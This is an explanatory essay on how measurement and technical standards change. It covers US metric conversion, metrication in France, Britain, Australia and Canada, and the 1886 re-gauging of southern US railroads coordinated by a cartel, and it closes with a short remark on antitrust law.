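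GAO found little evidence of large benefits from metric conversion. Many of the possible benefits depended on hard conversion, which means changing the size of the product itself. A soft conversion relabels a one-quart bottle as 0.95 litres, while a hard conversion replaces it with a one-litre bottle. Firms that redesign their products can cut the number of sizes they make, but GAO noted that they could also do this without switching from inches. Over 80% of the large corporations expected no significant change in their imports or exports, and fewer than 5% thought that units of measurement did much to deter exports compared with factors such as price and quality.

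GAO put the total cost of converting in the billions of dollars but said nobody could calculate it properly. Estimates tended to be high or low depending on the estimator's experience and views on conversion. One company said converting cost considerably less than it had expected.

Most respondents nevertheless believed conversion was coming, and 86% of the large corporations thought it inevitable. Of the 174 companies that called it definitely inevitable for their own business, 96% supported national conversion. GAO called this belief the "inevitability syndrome" and judged that it had driven conversion as much as any expected benefit had. But GAO found too little evidence to say whether conversion was inevitable, and 42% of the small businesses wrongly thought it was already compulsory. The name of the 1975 Act had misled people, as had the conversion plans of several federal agencies and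 a few very large companies.

Where there are network effects, the belief that conversion is coming can be self-fulfilling. Only 10% of the large corporations saw themselves as leaders in the change, while 55% said they were meeting customers' demands and 26% said they were following others. But a movement made up mostly of followers is also easy to stop. Once federal agencies began to withdraw their plans for conversion, the followers had less reason to expect it.

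The survey also suggests that the 1971 plan was practical. Of the large corporations, 82% thought they could complete conversion within ten years if it became compulsory. While 46% wanted the federal government to set target dates, only 14% wanted it to make conversion mandatory. Many companies apparently wanted a shared date to plan around and didn't think they needed a penalty to make them keep it.

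### Bottles, cars, petrol pumps and road signs

The drinks industry's conversion was close to a natural experiment. Federal rules already fixed the bottle sizes for wine and spirits. In the mid-1970s the Treasury's alcohol bureau replaced these with metric sizes, compulsory for wine from 1 January 1979 and for spirits a year later. The producers were willing, and GAO attributes their conversion to marketing rather than compulsion. But the rule also meant that no bottler had to wonder whether its competitors would convert.

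Other drinks had no such deadline. One soft drink company sold metric bottles successfully, and several others followed in some areas, usually when introducing a new container anyway. Brewers saw costs and no benefits, so they stayed with customary sizes. Dairies did the same, and already had simple sizes such as the quart and the gallon.

GAO found that unit prices for most wines and spirits that converted to metric sizes rose by up to 11% more than prices for products that hadn't converted. The largest increases were in the sizes that shoppers found hardest to compare. GAO checked prices only in places with some price control, so the figures may not hold for the whole country. A later study for the Metric Board concluded that stronger government guidance would have served the public better. The compulsory date solved the industry's coordination problem but didn't stop sellers from using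 the change to raise prices.

Car makers converted to metric though no rule required it. In GAO's survey, motor vehicles and industrial and farm equipment were the two industries in which most of the larger companies considered themselves leaders in metrication. The companies at the forefront didn't expect to sell much more abroad, so exports were not the main attraction. A major equipment maker said its chief reason was that working in one system was easier than working in two. A company with factories in several countries could get this benefit by converting on its own, even if the rest of America kept using inches.

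Large manufacturers that converted could also push their suppliers to convert. An official of a small-business association told GAO that a small supplier might have no choice but to convert if its largest customer had gone metric. No law required the supplier to change, but it would have to work from the customer's metric drawings.

Petrol stations had a good reason to try litres, because many pumps could not show prices above 99.9 cents and the price of a gallon was approaching a dollar. The Metric Board found through hearings that switching the pumps to litres would save at least $94 million compared with altering them to show higher prices, and it voted 13 to 1 to support the change. By 1981 state officials were reporting slow progress, and the U.S. Metric Association records that some stations, notably Standard Oil's in California, had gone back to gallons.

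The likely explanation is that drivers compare prices between stations. A price per litre is hard to compare with a price per gallon across the road, and customers may suspect a trick. The stations' reason for switching was also temporary, because litres gave a station no further benefit once it had a pump that could show a price of a dollar or more per gallon.

The attempt to convert road signs failed in a different way, because the government tried to make the change compulsory. In April 1977 the Federal Highway Administration, which distributes federal road money to the states, proposed that states start replacing speed limit signs with metric ones in July 1978 and finish by the end of 1979. The agency cited the 1975 Act as its authority, although that Act provided only for voluntary conversion. It had not studied the cost itself, and state highway officials had roughly estimated $110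 million for some 3.5 million signs.

The agency received more than 5,000 comments, 98% of them negative. No earlier proposal had drawn as many as 500. The day after the proposal appeared, a member of Congress introduced a bill to block the spending. The agency withdrew the plan in June. Its officials thought many of the letters reflected patriotism, tradition, fear of communism or an organised campaign. But opponents also raised practical objections. They said signs would be expensive and bring few measurable benefits, and that drivers might misread unfamiliar speed limits. Mechanics told GAO that stick-on speedometer scales would be inaccurate and that converting an odometer properly could cost over $100.

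In each successful conversion, somebody could get all the parties whose equipment had to match to switch. Whether the change was voluntary does not explain the results, since car makers converted by choice and the attempt to impose metric road signs collapsed within two months. The Treasury could make every bottler switch on the same day, and a car maker could change its designs and require its suppliers to follow. A petrol station had no control over the station across the road, and the Highway Administration had doubtful authority over the states. Every driver in the country would also have had to learn the new numbers, whereas wine buyers needed no new equipment and the 750-millilitre bottle was almost exactly the size of the old "fifth" of a gallon.

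### Federal agencies and state highways after 1988

By the late 1980s Congress was worried about American competitiveness and decided to start metric conversion with the government itself. The 1988 amendment made metric the preferred system for trade and commerce. It also required federal agencies to use metric in purchasing, grants and other business activities by the end of fiscal year 1992, where economically feasible. The mandate was soft, because agencies could make exceptions where metric was impractical, or where it would cause significant inefficiency or lose markets for American firms.

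According to the Congressional Research Service's *Metric Conversion and the Federal Role* (1997), auditors found in 1990 that most federal agencies had shown no commitment to converting. Compliance improved after President George H. W. Bush ordered every agency in 1991 to draw up a plan, and 29 of 36 agencies had reported their activities to Congress by 1993. The Department of Agriculture exempted programmes that directly affected farmers. The National Weather Service collected its data in metric and converted them to customary units for the public. Auditors noticed in 1994 that resistance was greater the more directly a proposed conversion affected the private sector or the public.

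In 1992 the Federal Highway Administration announced that from 30 September 1996 it would fund only road projects designed in metric, unless it granted an exception. States depended on this money, so the agency had become a gatekeeper. By 1997 over 40 states were surveying and designing new projects in metric, and states had spent nearly $71 million converting their standard plans, specifications and computer programs.

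Congress dropped the metric requirement while the states were still converting. In 1995 it barred the Federal Highway Administration from requiring metric designs before September 2000. A federal advisory commission then criticised metric road building as a burden on the states, and highway contractors complained about the cost. Supporters replied that most states had already done the work. In June 1998 Congress removed the deadline and left the decision to each state, the Federal Highway Administration reported.

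Water Online's trade article *Are we going metric now or later?* reports that 43 state highway departments were moving to metric when the 1998 law passed, and that a later count found 16 still working only in metric and seven using both systems. *Metric to U.S. Customary Units (English) Transition* (Leonardo, 2004) reports that California's department adopted metric in 1993 to comply with federal law and began to reconsider once the 1998 law made it optional. The department reaffirmed metric in 2002, but in July 2004 its director signed a decision to return to customary units. *Metric to U.S. Customary (English) Units Transition Plan* (Land, 2005) set out to implement that decision.

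These departments had already paid much of the cost of switching, and many still switched back. A transition past its tipping point should continue after the pressure that started it is removed, but the highway conversion had apparently not got that far. The states had converted their own drawings, but the contractors, fabricators and suppliers who used them still did much of their other work in inches. In the Federal Register (1999), the Highway Administration warned that states returning to inches would "perpetuate a confusing mix of measurement systems", but by then it could only recommend that they stay metric.

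Metric road signs made even less progress. When the agency asked for comments on them again in 1993, Congress banned federal funding for the signs, and the 1995 law prevented the agency from requiring states to pay. A 1996 study for the agency estimated that the change would cost $15.6 million if states replaced signs as they wore out, and that posting both units, the easiest option for drivers, would cost the most, at $826 million.

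Federal construction shows why hard conversion is difficult to impose. Agencies had begun to ask for some building products in round metric sizes so that the parts would fit together. Makers of concrete blocks and recessed light fittings objected because they would have had to change the dimensions of their products. In 1996 Congress prohibited agencies from specifying such sizes for those two products unless certain conditions were met, including that the metric version cost no more once installed. Most other suppliers could put metric figures on products they already made. Similarly, Congress had required both metric and customary units on most consumer package labels in 1992. Dual labels have lasted, perhaps because they require little of manufacturers or shoppers.

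### Are two systems good enough?

The voluntary approach to metric in the United States can be seen as reasonable, although the economist Justin Wolfers, in *Why Won't America Go Metric?* (2026), groups American measurement with keyboards as an example of "bad standards that don't die". Firms that gain from metric have been free to adopt it, and many have. According to NIST's *U.S. Metrication*, manufacturers that rely on international supply chains have gone furthest. A dairy that sells milk by the gallon to local shops would gain very little from switching, and voluntary adoption spared it an expense that a national deadline would have imposed.

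GAO's evidence supports much of this argument. It found no major benefit from conversion for most consumer products and suggested that shoppers might gain more from unit pricing, which shows the price per ounce or pound regardless of package size. On this view, the survival of customary units is not a market failure, just as the survival of QWERTY would not be one if no other keyboard were worth the retraining.

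GAO had no doubt that one system of measurement should predominate, though it took no position on which. It considered using both for any length of time inefficient and confusing. Firms that work with both have to keep two sets of parts, tools and drawings, schools have to teach both, and people make mistakes when they convert between them.

NIST's *Metrication Errors and Mishaps* collects some of the worst accidents involving unit errors. In the late 1990s NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $327.6 million mission, because a subcontractor's software did not properly convert customary units to metric. In 1983 an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel in flight because faulty unit conversions, along with other errors, had left it with about 10,000 kilograms of fuel when it needed 22,300. The pilot landed it safely at Gimli, Manitoba. In 1999 the crew of a Korean Air cargo plane leaving Shanghai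 was told to climb to 1,500 metres. The crew came to believe the figure was in feet, lost control while correcting their height and crashed, killing eight people.

These accidents are weaker evidence for American metrication than they first appear. Air Canada's staff had only recently begun using metric, so the conversion itself was partly responsible for the fuel error. The Korean Air crew were confused because most of the world's aviation measures altitude in feet, even in metric countries. A roller coaster at Tokyo Disneyland derailed in 2003 after someone ordered axles using old drawings that the park had kept when it converted its designs to metric. The Orbiter is the clearest American case, and NIST reports that NASA still attributes its difficulties with dual units to the aerospace industry's reluctance to change.

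The Orbiter also shows that the argument for letting each firm choose omits the costs to its customers. A supplier that keeps customary units saves the cost of converting, but its customers have to translate its figures and bear the loss if somebody gets them wrong. The supplier has little reason to consider those costs. Their total across the economy is unknown. GAO could not put a value on the benefits of conversion in 1978, and NIST says companies have kept converting since then without publishing what they spent or gained.

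## Metrication in France, Britain, Australia and Canada

Congress never required the whole United States to go metric, so the effect of such a law there is unknown. Other countries moved to metric units under very different degrees of compulsion. France imposed them on a population that mostly didn't want them. Britain relied on persuasion, Australia gave legal force to dates its industries had agreed on, and Canada made part of the change compulsory and then stopped enforcing it.

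### France: a law that traders ignored

France adopted the metric system in 1795, while its surveyors were still measuring the distance the metre would be based on, and settled the final standards in December 1799. Many people kept using the old measures. Sellers made the new units even less popular by rounding prices up when they converted them, according to National Geographic's *The French Revolution not only toppled a king* (2020). Napoleon dismissed the system as "tormenting the people with trivia". In 1812, when traders were still using the old units, he introduced a compromise between the two systems called the *mesures usuelles*, or customary measures. He also suspended the compulsory provisions of the 1795 law, according to a chronology by the US Metric Association.

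An American writer observed in 1813 that the new measures lay on French shop counters but that "the transactions are regulated by the old". The economics blog Conversable Economist takes the remark from Mihm's history of the American engineers. The writer added that the French government had failed despite having far more power over its people than the American government. Napoleon had already relaxed the metric law by then, so the remark is weak evidence of what shopkeepers did while the law was strict, but it fits the other accounts.

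A state can check that a shop owns a metre rule more easily than it can check how a buyer and a seller work out a price. If customers all still think in the old units and an inspection is unlikely, a shopkeeper has little reason to switch first, whatever the law requires.

In 1837 the French government decided to make metric compulsory again from 1 January 1840, which gave traders at least two years to prepare. *The decimal metric system* (Débarbat and Dumont, 2006) calls this a hard decision because the population had opposed the system from the start. The second law lasted, but by 1840 the French had lived alongside metric units for four decades, so familiarity may have helped as much as compulsion.

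### Britain's voluntary programme

In 1965, when more than half of British exports went to metric countries, the Federation of British Industries told the government that a large majority of its members favoured adopting the metric system. The government agreed that industry should convert sector by sector and hoped that most of it would finish by 1975. In 1969 it set up a Metrication Board to advise and coordinate, without compulsory powers. The Metrication Board (1980) complained in its final report that its terms of reference had also prevented it from campaigning for metric, a restriction that the US Metric Board shared.

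By 1980 the results differed widely between sectors:

| Sector | Arrangement | Position in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic packaged foods | Mostly legal cut-off dates, agreed with each trade | Over 95% by value in metric packs |
| Pipe and rolling tobacco | Voluntary change by the main manufacturers | Metric packs only, since mid-1979 |
| Engineering | Voluntary target of 75% metric output by the end of 1975 | Less than half of output metric |
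| Carpets and fabrics | Voluntary change from February 1975 | Partly reversed |
| Loose foods, such as meat and vegetables | Draft legal dates, which ministers withdrew in 1978 | Still imperial |

Shoppers disliked the idea of metric more than the experience of it. In an August 1979 survey, 46% of the people who knew about the change opposed it and 31% favoured it, but 84% thought they would cope when they had to. That month, margarine, butter and instant coffee were moving to metric packs. The Board and nine local authorities received 19,500 enquiries, of which only 38 were complaints about metrication.

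Engineering missed its target by a wide margin, although its leaders said they wanted the change. Shortly before the Board closed, its former chairman Lord Orr-Ewing told the House of Lords about five small companies. They had calculated that a complete change would cost them £320,000 in total and save them £709,000 a year, according to *Metrication government policy* in Hansard, Parliament's official record. Firms that believed such figures should have needed little persuading. The government agreed, and a minister told the Commons that changing was a matter for each firm's "commercial judgment" (Hansard, 1980).

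Industry replied that the savings depended on everyone else converting too. A joint committee of managers, unions and government had concluded in 1968 that manufacturers could convert economically only if the whole economy moved on a similar timetable. The Board's survey of small firms partly supports this. Some firms had trouble buying materials such as bright steel at a reasonable price, and most saw little reason to hurry, but none of those that had converted wanted to go back. The five companies may also have been too hopeful.

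### How carpets went back to square yards

In 1974 the Board warned ministers that shops would need a legal deadline to stop selling in imperial units. Without one, it expected some retailers to keep using them and deter the rest from changing. Sellers of fabrics and floor coverings tried to switch voluntarily anyway.

The trade agreed on a date, February 1975, and trained its staff. Baroness White, the Board's former deputy chair, told the Lords that almost all the big chains and department stores switched. One or two large retailers did not, and some small shops hesitated. Because the date was not legally binding, they could wait and see what happened to the others.

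Customers now had to compare prices per square metre with prices per square yard. A metre is only about 9% longer than a yard, but a square metre is about 20% larger than a square yard. A carpet at £10 a square yard therefore costs almost the same as one at £12 a square metre, but many shoppers chose the £10 carpet because its price looked lower. Humble, the Board's last director, suspects in *Historical perspectives* that the Board made this worse with a jingle that described a metre as "just a bit longer than a yard".

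Household budgets were tight, and the small shops decided they would do better with prices per square yard, which looked lower. Some shops that had converted to square metres said they were losing sales. They went back to square yards or displayed both prices, and the voluntary change failed.

Accounts differ on who abandoned metric first, and when. Humble blames a major high-street retailer that returned to square yards in 1977 and won a great deal of business. But on 8 March 1976 a member of Parliament was already complaining that public disquiet had forced the furnishing trades to abandon metric for carpets (Hansard, 1976), and White's account begins with the small shops. The Board's final report confirms the starting date, the holdouts and the return to yards, but it names no firm and gives no figures, saying only that some retailers "claimed that they lost sales". The order of events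 is therefore better established than the size of the loss.

Units of measurement usually work as a compatibility standard, but they did not in the carpet trade. A shop profited most from pricing in square yards when all its rivals had switched to square metres, because its prices then looked the lowest. This made the change a collective action problem, like the example of the ten firms and the costly safety standard. According to White, shops selling dress fabric avoided this problem because the designers of paper sewing patterns had converted quickly, so customers who used the patterns came in wanting metres.

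In 1976 Parliament gave ministers the power to set legal cut-off dates. The retail trades and consumer groups then agreed on programmes to end imperial sales of loose goods by the end of 1981, provided the law backed the dates. In March 1978 the minister John Fraser said he was "completely satisfied" that consumer and retail organisations generally supported the order covering carpets (Hansard, 1978). The government withdrew the draft orders in May. Humble says people suspected the trade secretary, Roy Hattersley, of worrying about votes at the coming election.

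Ministers asked the Metrication Board to try again for a voluntary agreement. The Board consulted about a hundred organisations in 1979, but no retail body would recommend a voluntary changeover to its members. The retail bodies said they would accept a legally binding timetable, because without one, shops outside the trade associations would keep using imperial units to win customers from those that switched. The new Conservative government ruled out further compulsory changeover dates and closed the Board in 1980.

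Some people welcomed this. Lord Monson told the House of Lords that people's preference for imperial units was a matter of individual freedom, and that manufacturers who already printed packaging in several languages could easily print two sets of measurements. His argument is partly convincing for exporters, but less so for a shopper comparing carpets at two shops, unless both shops display prices in both units.

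In 1994 an amended order finally required shops to price carpets, and anything else sold by area, per square metre. Hansard (1997) notes that they could still show an imperial price if it was no more prominent. Metric pricing became compulsory for loose foods at the start of 2000. British road signs still use miles, although the government had announced metric speed limits in 1969 and planned to introduce them in 1973, according to *50 years of metric road signs in Australia* (2024), from the campaigning site Metric Views.

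### Australia's agreed dates

Australia started metrication five years after Britain and had finished most of it by 1981. Before it started, an all-party Senate committee questioned 141 witnesses and unanimously endorsed the change, according to the Australian Senate.

Australia's short *Metric Conversion Act 1970* set no deadline, placed no duty on traders and contained no penalty, much like the American Act five years later. Unlike the American Act, it stated the goal of progressively making metric the "sole system of measurement" in the country. An Australian firm might not know how soon its suppliers would convert, but it had less reason to doubt that the country was moving to metric.

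Australia's Metric Conversion Board organised the work through some 160 committees, subcommittees and panels. Reid (2004) explains in *Metrication of Australia* that each industry nominated people senior enough to make decisions without asking permission. A committee drafted a plan for its sector, the Board sent the plan to everyone it might affect, and the sector often chose an "M-day" on which to change a key part of its business. In its final report, reprinted in the UK Metric Association's *Australian experience*, the Board concluded that a quick change was usually best. From 1 September 1972, for example, the weather bureau gave temperatures only in Celsius, having learned from other countries that people adapt more slowly when they hear both figures.

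Australia's changeover date for road signs, called M-day, was 1 July 1974. Workers had already put up covered metric signs beside the imperial ones. During July they uncovered the new signs and removed the old ones, converting nearly every sign in the country. Car makers had been fitting speedometers with both scales for about a year, the government had spent $200,000 on publicity, and the Metric Conversion Board had printed 2.5 million pamphlets. The slaughter on the roads that opponents had predicted did not happen. Three years later the American highway agency gave up a similar plan within two months.

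Kevin Wilks, who wrote the official history of Australia's metrication, called the change "largely voluntary". Sven's *And Now for Something Completely Different* quotes his explanation that governments passed no new law to enforce it after the 1970 Act. Where they needed compulsion, they replaced imperial units with metric ones in existing Acts and regulations. The Australian Senate's account goes further and describes metric as not compulsory at all.

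Three Australian states tried voluntary programmes for retailers. Britain's Metrication Board reports that these failed because customers were confused and the shops that converted were at a disadvantage. Laws then required shops to sell loose foods, and goods sold by length or area, in metric units. By 1979 most states and territories had banned imperial units for weighing, measuring and pricing these goods. Reid dates the conversion of food scales to 1974 and 1975 and records fines for retailers who refused.

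Australians also accepted metrication only up to a point. From 1978 the government restricted imports of some non-metric measuring devices, including tape measures in feet and inches. The restriction got some slow industries to convert, but many people thought they should be free to own such a tape at home. Several members of Parliament agreed with them, and the government withdrew the rules. International aviation, precision engineering and property advertising changed slowly or not at all.

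### Canada's court case and its retreat

Canada set up a Metric Commission in 1971. Its timetable was to have road signs in kilometres by 1977 and petrol pumps in litres by 1979, according to CKPG Today's *Happy Birthday, Celsius! Canada marks 50 years of metric-Imperial measurements*. Road signs, weather reports and postal rates were metric by 1980. Petrol stations could sell in either unit from January 1979, and 85% had converted by the time Britain's Metrication Board surveyed other countries for its final report. Litres were due to become compulsory at the end of 1980.

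The plan for shops was also voluntary until the retail trade asked for a law to ensure fair competition. Stores in three trial towns converted their food scales in the summer of 1979. Joe Clark's minority Conservative government then postponed the national programme, and Pierre Trudeau's Liberals restarted it in January 1982, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Metric Conversion*. After the last cut-off dates in December 1983, some 35,000 food stores could price and sell loose food only in metric units.

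Enforcement turned this into a dispute between parties. The Christian Science Monitor's *Canada may slow its conversion to metric system* reported that the government fined supermarkets that sold meat in pounds and prosecuted petrol stations that sold by the gallon. Thirty-seven Conservative members of Parliament opened a "Freedom to Measure" station near Ottawa that sold petrol in both litres and gallons. One of their leaders, Bill Domm, represented Peterborough, which had been one of the trial towns. An Ontario court then ruled in favour of two Toronto station operators. The government appealed and suspended enforcement of several consumer rules in the meantime, according to its 1984 bulletin.

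The Metric Commission closed on 31 March 1985. Trudeau's government had planned the closure by March 1983, according to Parliamentum's *A Presentation Comparing Metrication in Australia and Canada* (2026), although popular accounts connect it with Brian Mulroney's Conservatives, who won the 1984 election. Officials regarded the groundwork as finished. The retreat from enforcement was more important. After 1985, governments repealed many of the metric rules or stopped applying them, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Let's metricate*.

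Much of the change survived without them. According to another Government of Canada bulletin from 1984, almost every pump and food-store scale had already been converted when the court ruled, and the large oil companies refused to return to gallons. Businesses that had paid for the switch told the Monitor that going back would be too confusing. Many food shops, however, returned to advertising meat and vegetables by the pound. An oil company gains nothing by confusing drivers who compare stations, but a food shop's prices look lower by the pound because a pound is less than half a kilogram.

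### Did the laws make the difference?

Australia legislated for its shops and finished converting to metric, while Britain did not and stalled. This difference doesn't establish that compulsion works, because governments don't choose at random where to legislate. Australia's parties, unions and industries backed metric before Parliament passed anything, and much of the economy then converted by agreement. A country with that much support might have succeeded with or without compulsion. South Africa even planned to legislate only after a change had taken place, to consolidate it and prevent backsliding.

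Unpopular metrication laws also tend not to last. Napoleon suspended France's, Canada stopped enforcing some of its laws, and Australia dropped its import rules. Anyone who counts only the mandates still in force will therefore find mostly successful ones.

Comparisons within a country avoid part of the problem, because national attitudes to metric are roughly the same on both sides. The best example is the three Australian states where retailers failed to convert without a law and succeeded with one. The Metric Conversion Board claimed that the confusion disappeared overnight. In Britain, the trades had agreed to a timetable for both packaged and loose foods. Packaged foods, which had legal dates, converted, but loose foods lost their legal dates and did not. If Hattersley was thinking of the election, loose foods lost their dates for a reason that had little to do with whether butchers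 were ready.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of compulsion. Australian shoppers had had more practice with metric by the time the state laws took effect. A few large firms pack most of Britain's margarine, whereas thousands of butchers and greengrocers would each have had to convert their scales. Most of this evidence also comes from metrication boards, which wanted the laws. But retailers in Britain, Canada and New Zealand, who were not particularly keen on metric, also said they wanted or would accept a law that bound their competitors too. On balance, the case that compulsion mattered is fairly good for competitive retailing and much weaker elsewhere.

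A law sets both a common date and a penalty, and it is hard to tell which makes people switch. The date was enough for Australia's road signs, because the authorities that owned them had no competitors to worry about. New Zealand banned imperial units in retail sales from 30 June 1979, at the request of its retail federations, and most shops had given them up before the deadline, so there can have been few left to punish. This suggests that the date mattered more, although British carpet sellers also had a common date and it did not hold. A penalty may work even if nobody has to pay it, because it assures each shop that its competitors will also have to switch.

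A target date has to specify which firms must meet it. British engineers agreed that 75% of their industry's output would be metric by the end of 1975, so any firm could assume its own output was in the other 25%.

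## The railroad gauge change of 1886 in the American South

On 31 May and 1 June 1886, railroad companies across the American South moved one rail of almost every main line three inches inwards. About 13,000 miles of track changed width in roughly 36 hours, and trains from the rest of the country could then run on it. No law required the change. The companies had agreed on the new width and the date four months earlier, and most of them belonged to a cartel that also fixed their prices.

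### Why southern track was wider

Track gauge is the distance between the inside faces of the two rails. A train built for one gauge can't run on another unless the difference is very small. Most of the United States used 4 feet 8½ inches, a width that the English engineer George Stephenson had carried over from mining railways to the Liverpool and Manchester line. Many American engineers visited that line, and some came away with only a rough idea of the right width. Five feet appealed to them partly because it was a round number.

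According to *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, most of the South's first railroads used the narrower gauge, but none of them grew into a large network. A large network grew instead from the Charleston and Hamburg, a five-foot line in South Carolina. Charleston's merchants promoted a through route from their port to the Mississippi. The route reached Memphis in 1857, and later railroads copied its gauge so that they could connect to it. Private companies made nearly all these choices, but North Carolina's government banned five-foot track to keep trade flowing to the state's own ports.

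### What the break in gauge cost

In the 1850s, workers moved freight between trains by hand where the two gauges met, which delayed a shipment by a full day. By the 1870s, the usual way to convert a car was to lift it off its wheel sets with a steam hoist and roll in sets of the other gauge.

Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, explains why this was a poor substitute for matching track. Changing the wheels on one car took only minutes, but a long train might have to wait its turn. The railroads needed yards full of spare wheel sets, and a car on mismatched wheels damaged the track, had to travel slowly and could tip over on curves. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific railroad spent $33,355 on its breaks in gauge in 1885, or 21% of its net income. That figure excluded delays, extra engines and the freight it lost while loaded cars blocked its tracks.

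A railroad could rarely solve the problem alone. If a line on the edge of the South converted and its southern neighbours didn't, the break in gauge moved to the other end of the line. An interior line that converted alone would cut itself off from its neighbours without gaining a link to the North. Gross models two connecting railroads facing this choice and finds that the outcome is stable if both convert or if neither does, as with the ten firms choosing a compatibility standard.

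A few companies stood to gain enough to convert first. In 1881 the Illinois Central, which already used the narrower gauge further north, converted its 548-mile line from the Ohio River to New Orleans. A connecting railroad followed in 1882 and the Mobile & Ohio in 1885. These conversions put competing lines at a disadvantage and created new breaks of gauge inside the South. When several more railroads considered converting, the others had good reason to fear that the region's network would be split between two gauges.

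### Agreeing on a gauge and a date

Nearly all the major carriers in the region belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel formed in 1875 after a series of price wars. At its annual convention in July 1885, the members decided to convert the following year. They met again on 2 and 3 February 1886 to set the date and plan the work.

The southern railroads chose 4 feet 9 inches, the gauge of the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection to the north. They also expected locomotives and cars to be cheaper to convert to that gauge than to 4 feet 8½ inches, because the change was smaller. The half-inch difference between the two gauges had no practical effect on through traffic. A decade later the American Railway Association endorsed 4 feet 8½ inches in a non-binding resolution, and railroads adjusted most of the wider track over the next several years.

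### How they changed it in two days

The companies did much of the work in advance. Scientific American Supplement's *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 2* gives the account of an engineer who took part. Crews pulled about two of every three spikes from the inside of the rail to be moved, and drove new ones three inches further in to mark its new position. Mechanics moved wheels closer together and shifted each brake by an inch and a half. On 20 April the engineer's company practised on about 100 miles of lightly used line. It converted another 200 miles about a week before the main change, and men from its other divisions came to watch and help.

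On the day of the change, work generally began at 3:30 in the morning. Part 3 of the engineer's account describes gangs of 24 to 26 men, of whom six pulled spikes, four shifted the rail and twelve drove new spikes, while the others pushed a handcar and carried water. During the trial, one gang had converted five miles in just over five hours. Each man earned $1.50 regardless of when his gang finished. Some railroads offered prizes for speed, but most of those involved came to think this was unwise because the men pulled too many spikes beforehand and drove too few afterwards.

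The Louisville & Nashville alone hired 8,000 men to convert its 2,000 miles of track, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. On the engineer's lines, passenger trains were leaving again by 10 or 11 in the morning. Freight stopped across the South for about three days.

Gross scaled up the Louisville & Nashville's accounts to estimate that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money. The engineer, in Part 5, arrived at $1.33 million for 14,500 miles of track, 1,800 locomotives and 45,000 cars. Labour made up $730,000 of this, but the track work on the day of the change accounted for only $140,000. Another estimate, of $150 a mile, would put the total at about $2.2 million. These differences are unsurprising because costs per mile varied widely between companies.

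Even the highest of these figures is low for a railroad. In 1871 the Ohio and Mississippi had spent about $1,066 a mile to narrow its track, not counting the cost of locomotives or cars. The Cincinnati company's conversion cost only about 1.6 times what the company had been spending each year on its breaks in gauge.

### Who gained from the change

The cartel kept detailed records of its members' freight, and Gross used them to measure how the gauge change affected traffic. He studied 52 routes from Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore to 13 destinations in Georgia and Alabama, covering the three years before the change and the four years after it. Goods could travel all the way by rail, or by steamship to a southern port and then inland by rail. The sea route avoided the break in gauge, so the conversion did not directly improve it.

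Gross also compared short routes with long ones. Changing a car's wheels cost the same regardless of distance, so it added proportionally more to the cost of a short journey. If the gauge mattered, the railroads should have gained most on the shorter routes.

On the shortest quarter of the routes, the average share of freight going all the way by rail rose from 40% to 56% after the gauge change. On the longest quarter, it fell from 23% to 19%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Gross's estimates imply that on a 500-mile route, rail traffic rose by about 50% and steamship traffic fell by about 30%. The railroads' gain disappeared on routes of roughly 700 to 750 miles.

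Total freight, however, grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones. This comparison would miss an increase that was the same on every route, and Gross allows that four years may have been too short for new trade to develop. Prices barely changed either. The cartel's rate tables, which cover 36 of the 52 routes, show only a handful of changes between March 1886 and July 1887, all small increases.

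The railroads therefore seem to have kept most of the savings. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville & Nashville had returned 17 percentage points more than expected from the movement of other railroad shares. Gross found a similar rise for another railroad that crossed the South's border, but none for railroads in the interior. Customers who switched from steamships presumably got a service they preferred, but not a lower rate.

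### Did the railroads need a cartel?

Gross argues that the cartel gave the companies a place to agree on a gauge and a date, and that its fixed prices let them recover the cost of converting. In his model, two rival routes serve the same city and customers always choose the cheaper one. Competition then forces both to pass on to customers everything they save by converting. Neither can recover its investment, so they convert only if they collude on price.

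The argument about prices is the weaker of the two because it holds only if competition leaves a railroad none of its savings. A company in the Cincinnati railroad's position would have recovered the cost of converting in a little over three years even if it had kept only half of what it had been spending on the break in gauge. The Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, which were not members of the cartel, converted before it did.

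Railroads elsewhere had found other ways to share the gains. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines in Ohio and New Jersey and changed their gauge. Two American companies paid a substantial share of the cost when a Canadian railroad laid a third rail for their trains. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* describes the southern decision of 1886 as an agreement among the railroads' managers and assigns the cartel no role. Gross himself accepts that the South might eventually have converted without collusion, though perhaps later, more slowly or on a smaller scale.

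The cartel could monitor and punish its members. Its agents recorded traffic at stations, and its auditors checked the companies' books. An early scheme for sharing revenue had collapsed when members refused to pay what they owed, so the cartel made them deposit 20% of their revenue in advance. It denied through traffic to railroads that refused to join. If a competitor undercut its rates, the cartel cut them to destructive levels until the competitor gave in.

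Gross doesn't report that the cartel used any of these penalties to enforce the new gauge, and it probably didn't need to. A railroad that left its rails five feet apart on 2 June would have cut itself off from its neighbours, and everyone would have noticed. When British carpet shops tried to go metric, by contrast, a shop could win customers by not switching. The cartel may still have helped indirectly, because its members had kept their agreements for years and had reason to trust one another's promises.

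Other conditions also favoured the change. The decision-makers were few enough to meet at a convention, and the rest of the country had already settled on a gauge. Setting a single date limited the division of the region's network to days instead of years. The steamship companies in the cartel stood to lose traffic, but they had no track to convert, so they could not hold up the change by refusing to take part.

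### Coordination and competition law

Congress soon outlawed the cartel's methods. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned the sharing of traffic between competing railroads, and the cartel switched to fining members that broke its price rules. The Sherman Act of 1890 then prohibited agreements "in restraint of trade", and by 1897 the cartel had dissolved.

The legal researcher Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that American courts now condemn price fixing between competitors without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. An agreement on track gauge alone would probably be judged under the rule of reason today, because it connects networks and withholds nothing from customers, but the cartel's price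 fixing would not. If Gross is right that the fixed prices paid for the conversion, a strict ban on price fixing might have delayed it.

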